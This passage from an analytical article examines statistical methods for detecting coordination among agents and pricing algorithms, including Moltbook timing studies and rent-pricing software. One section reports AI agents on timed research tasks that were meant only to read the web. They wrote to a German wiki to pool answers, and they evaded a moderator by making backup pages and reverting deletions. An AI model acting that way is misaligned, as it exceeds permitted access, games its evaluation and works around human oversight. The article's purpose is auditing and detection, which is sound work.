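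The COVID-19 data had no labels. Among 119,298 accounts, AMDN-HAGE picked out two unusual groups with several thousand members each. Twitter had suspended about 12 percent of the accounts in each group, compared with 7.5 percent overall. This is weak evidence that the groups were coordinated, because Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons and most members of both groups were still active.

A Hawkes process also needs a lot of data, since it has a separate α for every ordered pair of accounts. With 2,025 accounts, that is about 4.1 million values to estimate. Zhang, Sharma and Liu (2021), in *VigDet*, point out that a few accounts dominate such data and most appear rarely. They therefore add prior assumptions, for example that accounts which often appear in the same sequences probably belong to the same group. This helps where the assumption holds, but ordinary users with shared interests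 also appear in the same conversations.

### Cross-correlograms and jittered times

A cross-correlogram tests for the same kind of dependence without assuming how a boost fades. It is a version of cross-correlation that works on exact event times. The auditor calculates the delay between every event by A and every event by B, and draws a histogram of the delays that fall within a chosen range.

Smart, Lambiotte and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Temporal Dependencies from Social Time Series with the Cross-Correlogram*, give the expected height of each bar if the two agents act independently and at constant rates:

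expected count = (number of A's events) × (B's rate) × (width of the bar)

If the two wiki agents each make 0.8 edits an hour for 500 hours, A makes about 400 edits. With bars five minutes wide, the expected height of each bar if they act independently is 400 × 0.8 × 1/12, or about 27, with a standard deviation of about 5. The boosts in the example would raise the bars on either side of zero to about 95, and the bars one hour away to about 33. The peak would be easy for an auditor to see. But it is symmetric, so it doesn't show which agent is influencing the other, and two unconnected agents that tended to be active at the same times would also produce a hump around zero.

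Interval jitter can separate these possibilities. The auditor cuts the record into windows of, say, an hour and moves each event to a random time within its own window. An edit at 10:02 could land anywhere between 10:00 and 11:00. Each agent keeps the same number of edits in every hour, but any finer relation between the agents' edit times is lost. The auditor makes a thousand jittered copies this way and draws a correlogram for each. If the original peak is taller than nearly all the copies' peaks, the agents acted closer together in time than their hourly activity can explain.

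The result depends on the length of the window. If the auditor used five-minute windows on the two wiki agents, the copies' peak would be almost as tall as the original's, and the test would miss the influence. Day-long windows would erase the agents' daily rhythms along with their responses, so shared working hours could produce a significant peak. No window works well when agents take hours to respond and their activity also rises and falls over hours. Smart and colleagues call this overlap the main weakness of jittering.

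One proposed method leaves the event times alone and changes the null model. The auditor estimates a smooth curve for each agent's rate over the day, then uses the two agents' curves to calculate the expected height of each bar in the correlogram. In one simulation, two unconnected processes each followed a 24-hour cycle, one six hours behind the other. The ordinary correlogram had a false peak at six hours, and using the daily curves as the null model removed it. The curve must have the right shape. Fitting a curve with one daily peak to activity that had two gave a false-positive rate of about 86 percent. Estimating the curve directly from the data avoided this problem.

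Smart and colleagues then analysed 3.1 million event times from X, formerly Twitter. For hashtags about television, they recovered real delays that matched known broadcast schedules and were caused by them.

### Thousands of agents on a German wiki

A 2026 incident on a wiki produced a public log of agents whose coordination is clear from what they wrote. In September, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that it had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

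The agents worked on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one task, they believed they had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a wait of more than 43 minutes before the next. Their developers had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. Once they could write to the wiki, they used it to ask each other for answers and pool their results. The collusion.wiki report calls this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage their developers had not intended. It is also explicit collusion, as the term is used for sellers, because the agents communicated.

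| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 May | The agents first write to DSE wiki, posting lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator discovers the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents begin to message each other explicitly |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and makes a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ |
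| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents abruptly stop, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July |

The Nightingale researchers think OpenAI discovered the message board and intervened. The order of events fits this explanation, but the researchers had no access to OpenAI's internal records or to the agents' reasoning. They also could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

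The log is large but incomplete. The wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters, so some deleted pages are unrecoverable. The researchers removed ordinary human traffic from the public data, except for the moderators' deletions. The agents also used other sites. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that later findings pointed to agent activity before and after the period the original report covered.

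The edit log also does not record reading, which is an even larger gap. If one agent posts an answer and twenty others use it without replying, the log contains a single event. A timing test can therefore detect an exchange only if the recipient also writes something.

### Murtuza's permutation tests

The messages show that agents relayed answers, so the wiki can be used to test whether timing alone would have revealed the coordination. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed 13,692 revisions by 3,102 agents. That is an average of fewer than five revisions per agent, too few to estimate a separate Hawkes influence for each of the 9.6 million ordered pairs of agents.

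Murtuza used a permutation test instead. The test counts the pairs of revisions that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. It then repeatedly shuffles the agents' names across the revisions and counts again. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled counts, different agents edited the same page around the same time more often than expected by chance.

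The first version of the test seemed to show exactly this, but its result was guaranteed. The program had already discarded every pair of revisions by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent. For example, suppose a page has three revisions in one day, by A, A and B. Discarding the pair by A leaves two pairs, both cross-agent. Of the three ways to arrange the names, one keeps both pairs cross-agent and the other two turn one of them into a same-agent pair. No arrangement can produce more cross-agent pairs than the original, and with millions of pairs, practically every shuffle will produce fewer, whatever the agents did.

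Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs. The corrected test forms the pairs without using the names. Its main version covers agents with at least five revisions and leaves out eight busy general-purpose pages. In that version, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6 percent) were cross-agent, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, which is evidence against coordination.

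The reason is the number of same-agent pairs, which was 3,110. If the 606 agents in this version had been equally active, two revisions picked at random would have had the same author about 0.15 percent of the time, giving roughly 40 pairs. Unequal activity raises that figure, but a single agent would have to make about a third of all revisions to bring it near 3,110. Murtuza attributes the excess to agents building long pages of links over several consecutive edits.

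The test is a poor measure of coordination because shuffling names across the whole wiki spreads each agent's revisions over 2,647 pages, as if agents chose a page at random for every edit. Real editors return to the page they are working on whether or not they are coordinating with anyone. The test correctly rejected an implausible null model. The agents' editing sessions were so prominent that they could have hidden a great deal of cooperation.

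A better null model would keep each agent's run of edits on a page together and move the whole run in time, much as jittering moves single events. The auditor could then test whether different agents' runs on the same page were closer together in time than expected. The window should also fit the task, because the agents' questions came minutes or hours apart and two revisions within the same 24 hours could belong to different rounds. An agent that replied on another page would not form a pair.

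Names are another difficulty. If one agent posted under two names, the test would count its own consecutive edits as cross-agent pairs.

### Why every p-value was the same

Murtuza reports almost the same p-value, about 0.0009995, for four versions of the corrected test that differ in how active an agent had to be to count. This agreement comes from the method. The usual formula for a permutation test is

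p = (number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real data + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or 0.0004998. Doubling it to allow for deviations in both directions gives 0.0009995. All four results equal this minimum, so they show only that no shuffle was as extreme as the real data. With 100,000 shuffles, the minimum would have been 0.00002. The flawed first test, which did not double its p-value, also returned the lowest value possible.

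The counts are more informative than the p-values. The last column below is calculated from Murtuza's totals and percentages.

| Minimum revisions per agent | Pairs | Cross-agent share | Same-agent pairs, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.4% | 3,480 |
| 3 | 42,362 | 92.0% | 3,410 |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.6% | 3,110 |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.7% | 1,980 |

The cross-agent share falls as the minimum number of revisions per agent rises. Much of the decline occurs because an agent with a single revision can't form a same-agent pair, so leaving it out removes only cross-agent pairs. Raising the minimum from one revision to three removed about 19,350 cross-agent pairs and about 70 same-agent pairs. Murtuza's suggestion that more prolific agents return to their own pages more often could therefore explain only part of the decline.

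Including the eight excluded pages has an even larger effect. It raises the number of pairs about twentyfold, from 27,162 to 556,513, and the cross-agent share to 95.2 percent. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of revisions, so a page with 10 revisions in one day has 45 pairs, while a page with 100 has 4,950. The page that Murtuza identifies as almost certainly the wiki's front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, so a test that included it would mostly measure activity on that page.

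Leaving such pages out can also discard relevant activity. Agents repeatedly vandalised this front page, the moderator restored it at least nine times, and it contained much of the agents' most quoted communication. However, nearly every visitor may edit a front page, so two agents who do so on the same day may be unconnected. An alternative would be to keep every page but give each one equal weight, so that a single busy page could not decide the result.

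### What the messages add

Murtuza also measured communication from the text. A first search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 revisions. After reading samples, Murtuza added the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and references to numbered rounds, and the count rose to 4,320, or 31.6 percent of the total. In a check of 132 of these revisions, each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. The check doesn't show whether each revision passed on useful information or how many messages the search still missed.

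Together, the two kinds of evidence give a small sign of interaction. Of the revisions flagged as communication, 73 percent directly followed a different agent's revision to the same page within 24 hours. Murtuza's figures imply about 57 percent for the other revisions. Agents were therefore more likely to use this vocabulary on pages where another agent had recently written. But the comparison includes busy pages, where almost any revision follows someone else's, so the difference may partly reflect where agents posted their messages.

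An auditor with only the timestamps would probably have concluded that the agents were mostly working on their own pages. The messages show that many were sharing answers. The aggregate timing test missed this coordination, which is obvious to anyone who reads the messages.

### Did the deletions work?

Murtuza used the same log for a simple event study of the moderator's deletions, comparing, for each deletion, the number of revisions to that page in the seven days before and the seven days after. Pages had 0.6 fewer revisions on average afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletion suppressed activity more often than it provoked a response.

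Edits did fall after deletions, but they could have fallen for other reasons. Agents had to create a page before the moderator could delete it, so most deletions followed recent activity. For example, an agent might edit a page three times on Monday, finish its task and never return. If the moderator deletes the page on Tuesday, the study records three revisions before the deletion and none after. The counts would have been the same if the moderator had done nothing. Pages other than the front page averaged fewer than three revisions, so short-lived pages like this one were probably common.

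The problem is worse if the moderator tended to delete pages when activity on them was highest, for example by working from a list of recent changes. Activity usually falls after a peak, so a comparison that starts at the peak will usually show a decline even if deletion has no effect.

The agents' sudden stop on 22 June also affects the comparison. For a page deleted on 20 June, the following week contained at most two days of normal agent activity and five days with almost none. If OpenAI shut the agents down, as the Nightingale researchers believe, the shutdown caused part of the drop in activity that the study attributes to the moderator.

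The tiny p-value does not help with any of this. It is a measure of how unlikely the fall would be by chance, and its calculation assumes that the study's 3,969 deletions are independent. But one moderator made them all over a few weeks, some pages were deleted several times, and the same shutdown affected every page.

Counting edits page by page also misses responses that happen elsewhere. If an agent responded to the deletions by making a backup page starting with ZZZ, the counts for the deleted page would show only a loss of activity. The dataset also contains direct evidence of resistance, linking 62 revisions by 53 different agents to the specific deletion each one reversed. These reversals don't show that the agents agreed to restore deleted content, since each could have seen that its page was missing and put it back.

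The alphabetical order that the agent noticed on 19 June suggests a better comparison. If the moderator deleted pages alphabetically, the date of each deletion depended on the page's name and not on how busy the page was. An auditor could compare, over the same days, pages starting with D that the moderator had just deleted and pages starting with M that were still up. A shutdown or a lull in the agents' tasks would affect both groups. The comparison would work only for pages that agents had named before they noticed the pattern.

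Murtuza describes two data-processing errors, either of which could have led an auditor to report that the agents ignored the moderator. The first attempt matched none of the 5,217 recorded deletions to a page's history, because page names had a prefix in one file but not in another. Fixing this produced the 3,969 matches. The program had also removed agents with few revisions before looking for responses to deletions, which excluded agents that appeared once, restored a page and left.

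### Regular and irregular posting on Moltbook

An auditor may need to know whether accounts are acting on their own before asking whether they coordinate. This question arose with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness and founded a religion. People could prompt their agents to write such posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human prompting from autonomous activity by measuring how regularly each agent posted.

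Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent following this "heartbeat" would post at steady intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

If an agent's posts are 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours apart, the coefficient of variation of the intervals is about 0.04. If the posts are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 15.7 hours apart, the average interval is still four hours, but the coefficient is about 1.7. Events that occur at random at a constant rate have a coefficient of 1.

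Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell in the first group and 54.8 percent in the second. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with an agent in the autonomous group.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) instead linked irregular timing to automation. The researchers examined the 100 most active agents still present at the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Their typical intervals were under four minutes and often under one. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person could prompt an agent at that pace, so the researchers concluded that these accounts were automated and worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods.

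The two results are partly compatible. Li used only the times of posts, because comments are often reactions to other agents, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts and comments. An agent could post on a regular schedule and comment in bursts. The 100 busiest accounts are also unusual. And a person could start an automated script at irregular times, making the account both automated and human-influenced. Even so, Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding means that irregular timing alone cannot show that a person was prompting the agent.

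An agent with a steady heartbeat can post irregularly without any human involvement. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents checked Moltbook every 30 minutes by default and did not necessarily post each time. If an agent has a one-in-eight chance of posting after each check, it posts every four hours on average. The coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − 1/8), or about 0.94, just below Li's threshold for human influence. An outage can raise the coefficient above that threshold. For example, forty regular four-hour intervals plus one 44-hour gap give a coefficient of 1.24 unless the analyst removes the gap.

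Li's main validation comes from an outage in which a security breach closed the site for what Li describes as 44 hours. Operators had to reconnect their agents when it reopened. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose from 9.2 percent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the first few days after the restart. Li attributes this rise to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the first conclusion.

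The reset is a doubtful test because someone had to reconnect the autonomous agents too. A quick return suggests that an agent's owner was attentive, but not that the owner dictated its posts. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to check the classification against.

Li draws a stronger inference from the gaps between comments by four accounts. These accounts wrote about 32 percent of the comments in the main sample, nearly all on 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, so accounts reacting separately would probably have been minutes apart. Li infers that one operator's script went through the posts and commented from each account in turn. The four accounts' comments varied more in content than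 ordinary ones, which Li says could point to several operators or to one using varied prompts. If a single script did control all four, their close timing reflects a shared instruction, and an auditor who counted them as four agents would mistake one operator for a group.

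## Separating a common signal from mutual influence

A common signal can make four accounts running one operator's script look like a group, or two sellers using one wholesaler's price list look like a leader and a follower. The agents' own records may fit a common signal and mutual influence equally well. To tell them apart, an auditor needs outside information, such as a measurement of the signal or knowledge of an event that reached only one of the agents.

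### How a shared cost creates a false link

Suppose a cost changes at random every period, with a variance of 1 and no relation to its own past. Seller A passes the cost on after one period and seller B after two. Each also adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Measured from their averages, the prices are

aₜ = cₜ₋₁ + uₜ

bₜ = cₜ₋₂ + vₜ

Neither seller ever sees the other's price. Each price has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A's previous price, aₜ₋₁, equals cₜ₋₂ + uₜ₋₁, so it contains the same cost that B is now passing on. The covariance between aₜ₋₁ and bₜ is therefore 1, and the share of B's variance that A's past explains is

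covariance² / (A's variance × B's variance) = 1 / (1.25 × 1.25) = 0.64

B's own past prices don't help predict its next price, because costs are independent from one period to the next. Adding A's last price to a Granger regression cuts the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45. With 300 periods of data, the F statistic would be about 530, far above the 3.9 needed for significance. The reverse test finds no link, because B's past prices reflect only costs that A has already passed on. The auditor therefore sees a strong one-way link from A to B, as if B were copying A.

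The link disappears once the auditor adds cₜ₋₂ to both regressions. This cost accounts for everything in B's price except vₜ, which A's past prices don't help predict, so the error variance is 0.25 whether or not the regression includes them.

If B copied A, so that bₜ = aₜ₋₁ + vₜ, its price would also contain A's noise, which the cost can't explain. Adding A's past prices to a regression that already includes the cost would then halve the error variance, from 0.50 to 0.25. The evidence of influence comes from movements in A's price that are unrelated to the cost. If A passed on the cost exactly, there would be no such movements, and no regression could distinguish the two explanations.

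The auditor also has to measure the cost accurately and include it at the right delay. Using cₜ₋₁ instead of cₜ₋₂ would leave the whole false link in place. A similar problem arises if the auditor uses a published wholesale index that differs from the true cost by an error with a variance of 0.25. A's price is then a second noisy measure of the same cost, and combining it with the index gives a better estimate than the index alone. A's past therefore still removes about 20 percent of the remaining prediction error, and F is about 70. A significant link that survives a control for costs may only mean that the cost data are poor.

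### Clocks and copies of the same program

An auditor can control for a shared schedule in a regression more easily than for a shared cost, provided the auditor knows which schedule the agents follow. Germany's noon rule sets such a schedule by law, and many programs run on the hour. The auditor can compare each agent's actions with its usual activity at that time of day.

The common signal may also be a hidden third agent that prompts both A and B. Mossel and Sridhar's test for event logs handles this case better than a sudden burst at noon. The hidden agent can produce the sequence "A, then B" within a very short window only if three events fall close together, which is much rarer than two. Mossel and Sridhar show that the test can therefore judge a pair without records of any other agent. The test works only if influence causes an immediate jump in activity, so it would miss a program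 that always waits three hours. Their proof also uses a record of length log(n)¹⁰⁰ for n agents, which is about 10³⁶ units of time for ten agents. The proof shows how slowly the required length grows as agents are added, but this length can't be used to estimate how many days of data an auditor needs.

Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same choices when given the same inputs. In Lee's simulated markets, every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00 before it could have seen a rival's price. Because this similarity doesn't come from an outside event, there is no outside series to add to the regression to control for it.

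### Price experiments that coincide

Two copies of a program can even end up at the monopoly price without observing each other. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers whose software experiments with prices as if there were no competitors. Such software treats each possible price as a slot machine with an unknown payout, an approach known as a multi-armed bandit. In their main example, the program gives each price an index and always charges the price with the highest one:

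index = average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the program has tried the price. The second term is large for prices the program has rarely tried, so the program returns to them occasionally. A seller with no competitors would find its best price this way.

Suppose there are only two prices, and a seller's profit depends on both sellers' choices as follows:

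| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller charges high | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Seller charges low | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so competitive sellers would both charge it and earn 0.4.

Each program begins by trying each price once. If both start with the high price, each records a profit of 0.6 for high and 0.4 for low. Because their records are identical, they choose the same price in the third period and in every period after that. If they start with opposite prices, each records 0.1 for high and 0.8 for low, so their records are again identical and their prices match from the third period on. From then on, neither program records the profit from charging the low price alone. With more trials, each program's estimates approach 0.6 for high and 0.4 for low. After a matched start, the programs would charge the low price in only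 about 650 of the first million periods.

Hansen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever profits contain no random noise. Noise makes the two records differ, so the programs experiment at different times and discover that undercutting pays. To see how much noise this takes, they simulated two sellers choosing among 91 prices, each with sales of 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price). The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. They ran each setting 500 times for two million periods and looked at the last thousand periods of each run.

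| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the sellers' prices ended within one cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

If both sellers charged 0.75, the collusion index Δ would be 0.98.

In an online appendix, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) attribute the high prices to sellers misjudging demand. When a seller raises its price by 10 cents, its sales fall by 0.09 if the rival's price stays the same, but by only 0.03 if the rival makes the same change at the same moment. If the two prices always move together, a seller that ignores its rival therefore underestimates how sensitive its customers are to its price. It estimates its demand as 0.48 − 0.3 × (own price), and the best price for that demand is 0.80, which is the monopoly price.

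Two further simulations support this explanation. When the programs chose a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the most profitable one so far, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller instantly copied the other's price, the median was between 0.65 and 0.80. Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly argued that seemingly collusive outcomes in Q-learning, another way for programs to learn by trial and error, may come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Bichler and colleagues describe later work by Abada and others in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored at random often enough.

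The sellers in the two-price example are not colluding tacitly, because neither expects the other to respond. Either could earn 0.8 instead of 0.6 by charging the low price while the other charged the high one. An auditor would still find simultaneous price changes and near-monopoly profits. Hansen and colleagues add that sellers may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", that is, to keep software that makes this mistake. The prices would look the same whether or not the owners had chosen the software for this reason.

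Hansen and colleagues found suggestive evidence in Amazon prices that another team had recorded every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. They calculated the correlation between the top two sellers' prices for each of 830 products. The values clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. For products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers also charged more relative to the other sellers. But the researchers could not see the sellers' costs or programs, and shared wholesale costs would also produce correlations near 1.

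### Shocks to one agent and agents that cannot see each other

When an auditor can't measure the common signal, they can instead use a shock that hits only one agent. If a flood in A's warehouse raises A's costs, and B raises its price after A does, a shared cost is not the reason for B's increase. BP's skipped Wednesdays in Perth served the same purpose. In the equations above, such an event is a change in uₜ that the auditor can date.

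The shock must not reach B by another route, but it often can through customers. In the earlier example of a fast and a slow seller, each dollar added to the slow seller's price sent customers to the fast seller and raised the fast seller's most profitable price by 25 cents. A program that tracks only its own sales could learn to make this increase without observing its rival's price. In that case, the shock would show that A's price influenced B's, but not that B was observing it.

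Another remedy is to find agents that receive the signal but cannot observe each other. An auditor might take shops that buy from the same wholesaler and compare neighbouring pairs with pairs in distant towns. If A's past explains 64 percent of B's variance in both groups, being neighbours adds nothing. If it explains 80 percent among neighbours and 64 percent among distant pairs, something besides the wholesaler also affects the neighbours. The comparison works only if the signal reaches both groups with the same delays and the same amount of noise. Neighbours also share weather, roadworks and local demand, any of which could explain the difference.

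The comparison group should also run the same software as the suspects, because Hansen and colleagues' programs acted in step without observing each other. If the distant shops used a different program, the auditor could see the neighbours' experiments coincide and wrongly conclude that the neighbours were observing each other.

### Do prices rise as more sellers adopt the software?

A shared vendor is harder to classify than a shared cost, because its software can be a harmless common input or the means of carrying out an agreement. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) derives a test from the vendor's incentives. In its model, the software's legitimate advantage is tracking changes in demand that sellers can't track themselves, and the vendor designs it to maximise its own fee income.

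If sellers decide independently whether to subscribe, each will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. Building a markup into the software would raise subscribers' profits, but it would help a seller without the software even more, because that seller could undercut them. The markup would therefore reduce the fee sellers were willing to pay, so the vendor earns the most by keeping the average price at the competitive level, however many sellers subscribe.

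If the sellers have agreed to subscribe together, none of them can stay out and undercut the rest. The vendor then maximises their joint profit. The more sellers the agreement covers, the fewer outsiders remain to undercut it, and the higher the price. Suppose, as in the example of the fast and slow sellers, that sellers have no costs, but that each now sells 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rivals' average price) units. Harrington's formulas then give these average prices:

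| Share of sellers using the software | Users, if they subscribed independently | Users, if they agreed to subscribe | Other sellers, if the users agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.33 | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 3.90 | 3.41 |
| 75% | 3.33 | 4.35 | 3.54 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 5.00 | none |

To run the test, an auditor regresses users' prices on the share of sellers who have adopted the software. This requires the vendor's customer list, those users' prices, data on other influences on price such as costs, and markets or periods with different adoption rates.

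The test uses the average level of prices because parallel price movements would be misleading evidence of an agreement. In Harrington's model, users' prices respond more strongly to demand as adoption grows, with or without an agreement. In the example, a one-unit rise in demand raises users' prices by 29 cents when a quarter of sellers have the software and by 50 cents when all do. Users' prices would therefore move more closely together even if the sellers had subscribed independently. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, also find no markup but stronger responses to demand in a model where sellers can reject the recommended prices and the vendor can drop sellers that do.

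These stronger responses can also bias the test. Suppose the auditor's data all come from a boom in which demand is two units above the level the software treats as normal. Independent users would charge about 3.90 at 25 percent adoption and 4.33 at full adoption, and the test would wrongly indicate an agreement. The test could also miss a real agreement if sellers with high costs adopt first, because users' average price could then fall as lower-cost sellers join.

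A larger difficulty is that the test assumes the vendor would not raise prices without an agreement. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, accepts that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or knowledge. If the vendor sold the kind of experimenting software that Hansen and colleagues studied, prices could also rise by accident as more sellers adopted it. A positive result is therefore better evidence that the software weakens competition than that its users made an agreement. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing software retained him after he had begun the study.

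### Apartment rents in the United States

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studies software that recommends rents to apartment managers. Two programs dominated the market, RealPage's YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. RealPage later settled a US government lawsuit over its software. Calder-Wang and Kim used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used each program and when they started. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. In 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

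Yearly data can't show who changed rents first, so the study relies on rent levels and occupancy. During the 2008 to 2010 recession, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. Collusion can't explain the rent cuts, which indicate that the software adjusted rents to market conditions more closely, so its users' rents would have moved together even without coordination.

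Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Strong local demand would have raised both rents and occupancy, so it can't be the whole explanation. But a local increase in costs could raise rents and lower occupancy.

Comparing the two programs provides a partial check on whether shared costs explain the pattern. Local wages and repair costs are the same for a YieldStar building and an LRO building on the same street. If shared costs were the explanation, a YieldStar building's rent should also rise with the share of LRO users nearby, but Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of this kind. The check would fail if costs had risen only where one program's users were concentrated.

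Their main test compares the hypothesis that each owner maximises its own profit with the hypothesis that all users of a program maximise their joint profit. They first estimated demand in ten cities. A 1 percent rent increase at a typical building would reduce the number of apartments rented there by about 3.3 percent, but the same increase at every building in the data would reduce the total by only 1.3 percent. Joint pricing would therefore support a higher markup.

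Each hypothesis implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. Under the correct hypothesis, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to factors that affect only markups, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby. The test measures which hypothesis comes closer to meeting this condition. A statistic above 1.96 significantly favours joint pricing.

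| Users of | Years | Test statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| YieldStar | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| Either program, after RealPage bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

A further test found no significant evidence of joint pricing between LRO and YieldStar users before the purchase. The weaker result after the purchase is plausible because RealPage continued to run the programs separately. The results for 2009 to 2017 also held when Calder-Wang and Kim treated all buildings under one management company as having a single owner. However, the test only compares two hypotheses, and the one it favours could be wrong. It also depends on finding factors that do not affect costs.

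Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, although $24.90 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.25 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing Algorithms*. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argues that the effect should be small, because a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a rival over its rent, so rivals gain little by coordinating with it.

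The study can't establish how joint pricing came about. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possibilities, including instructions in the software to maximise joint profit, errors in estimating demand, and the correlated experiments that Hansen and colleagues describe.

### Signals that agents use to coordinate

Agents can use a common signal to coordinate, although the remedies so far treat such a signal as an innocent explanation. The economist Robert Aumann described this possibility in 1974 as a correlated equilibrium. Each player takes the action that a signal assigns, and no player can gain by deviating as long as the others follow their assignments.

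Suppose two shops decide each week whether to hold a sale. The table gives their weekly profits, with shop A's first:

| | B holds a sale | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds a sale | 1, 1 | 8, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 8 | 5, 5 |

If each shop decides at random, the only stable outcome is for both to hold sales half the time, which earns each an average of 4.5. They can do better by following the calendar, with A holding sales in odd weeks and B in even weeks. Each then alternates between earning 8 and 4, an average of 6. In an odd week, A would earn only 5 by skipping its sale and B would earn only 1 by holding one, so neither shop has to watch or threaten the other to keep the schedule going.

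If an auditor adds the week number to a Granger regression, the week number predicts both shops' sales perfectly, and neither shop's past sales improve the prediction. Adding the shared cost gave the same result in the first example, where the two sellers were ignoring each other. These shops are using the calendar to coordinate, so the same result doesn't show that they are acting independently.

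A common signal alone can't sustain every profitable arrangement. In Hansen and colleagues' two-price game, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so a seller told to charge the high price would charge the low one instead. Sellers would keep prices high only if they also expected rivals to respond to a cut. The Perth petrol chains had learned to match one another's prices. By the time they were raising prices every Thursday without a leader, they seem to have had both that expectation and a common signal, the day of the week. An auditor who controlled for the day of the week would have removed part of the coordination from the data.

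The signal can also be private. A pricing vendor may send each landlord a different recommendation, which the landlord follows because it is the best response to what the others are probably being told. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) applies an extension of Aumann's idea, the Bayes correlated equilibrium, to RealPage. It calculates all the cost levels that could explain the observed rents if landlords were maximising their own profit in a single period, whatever information the software gave them. If none of those costs is realistic, better information cannot explain the rents, and the prospect of punishment must have deterred landlords from undercutting.

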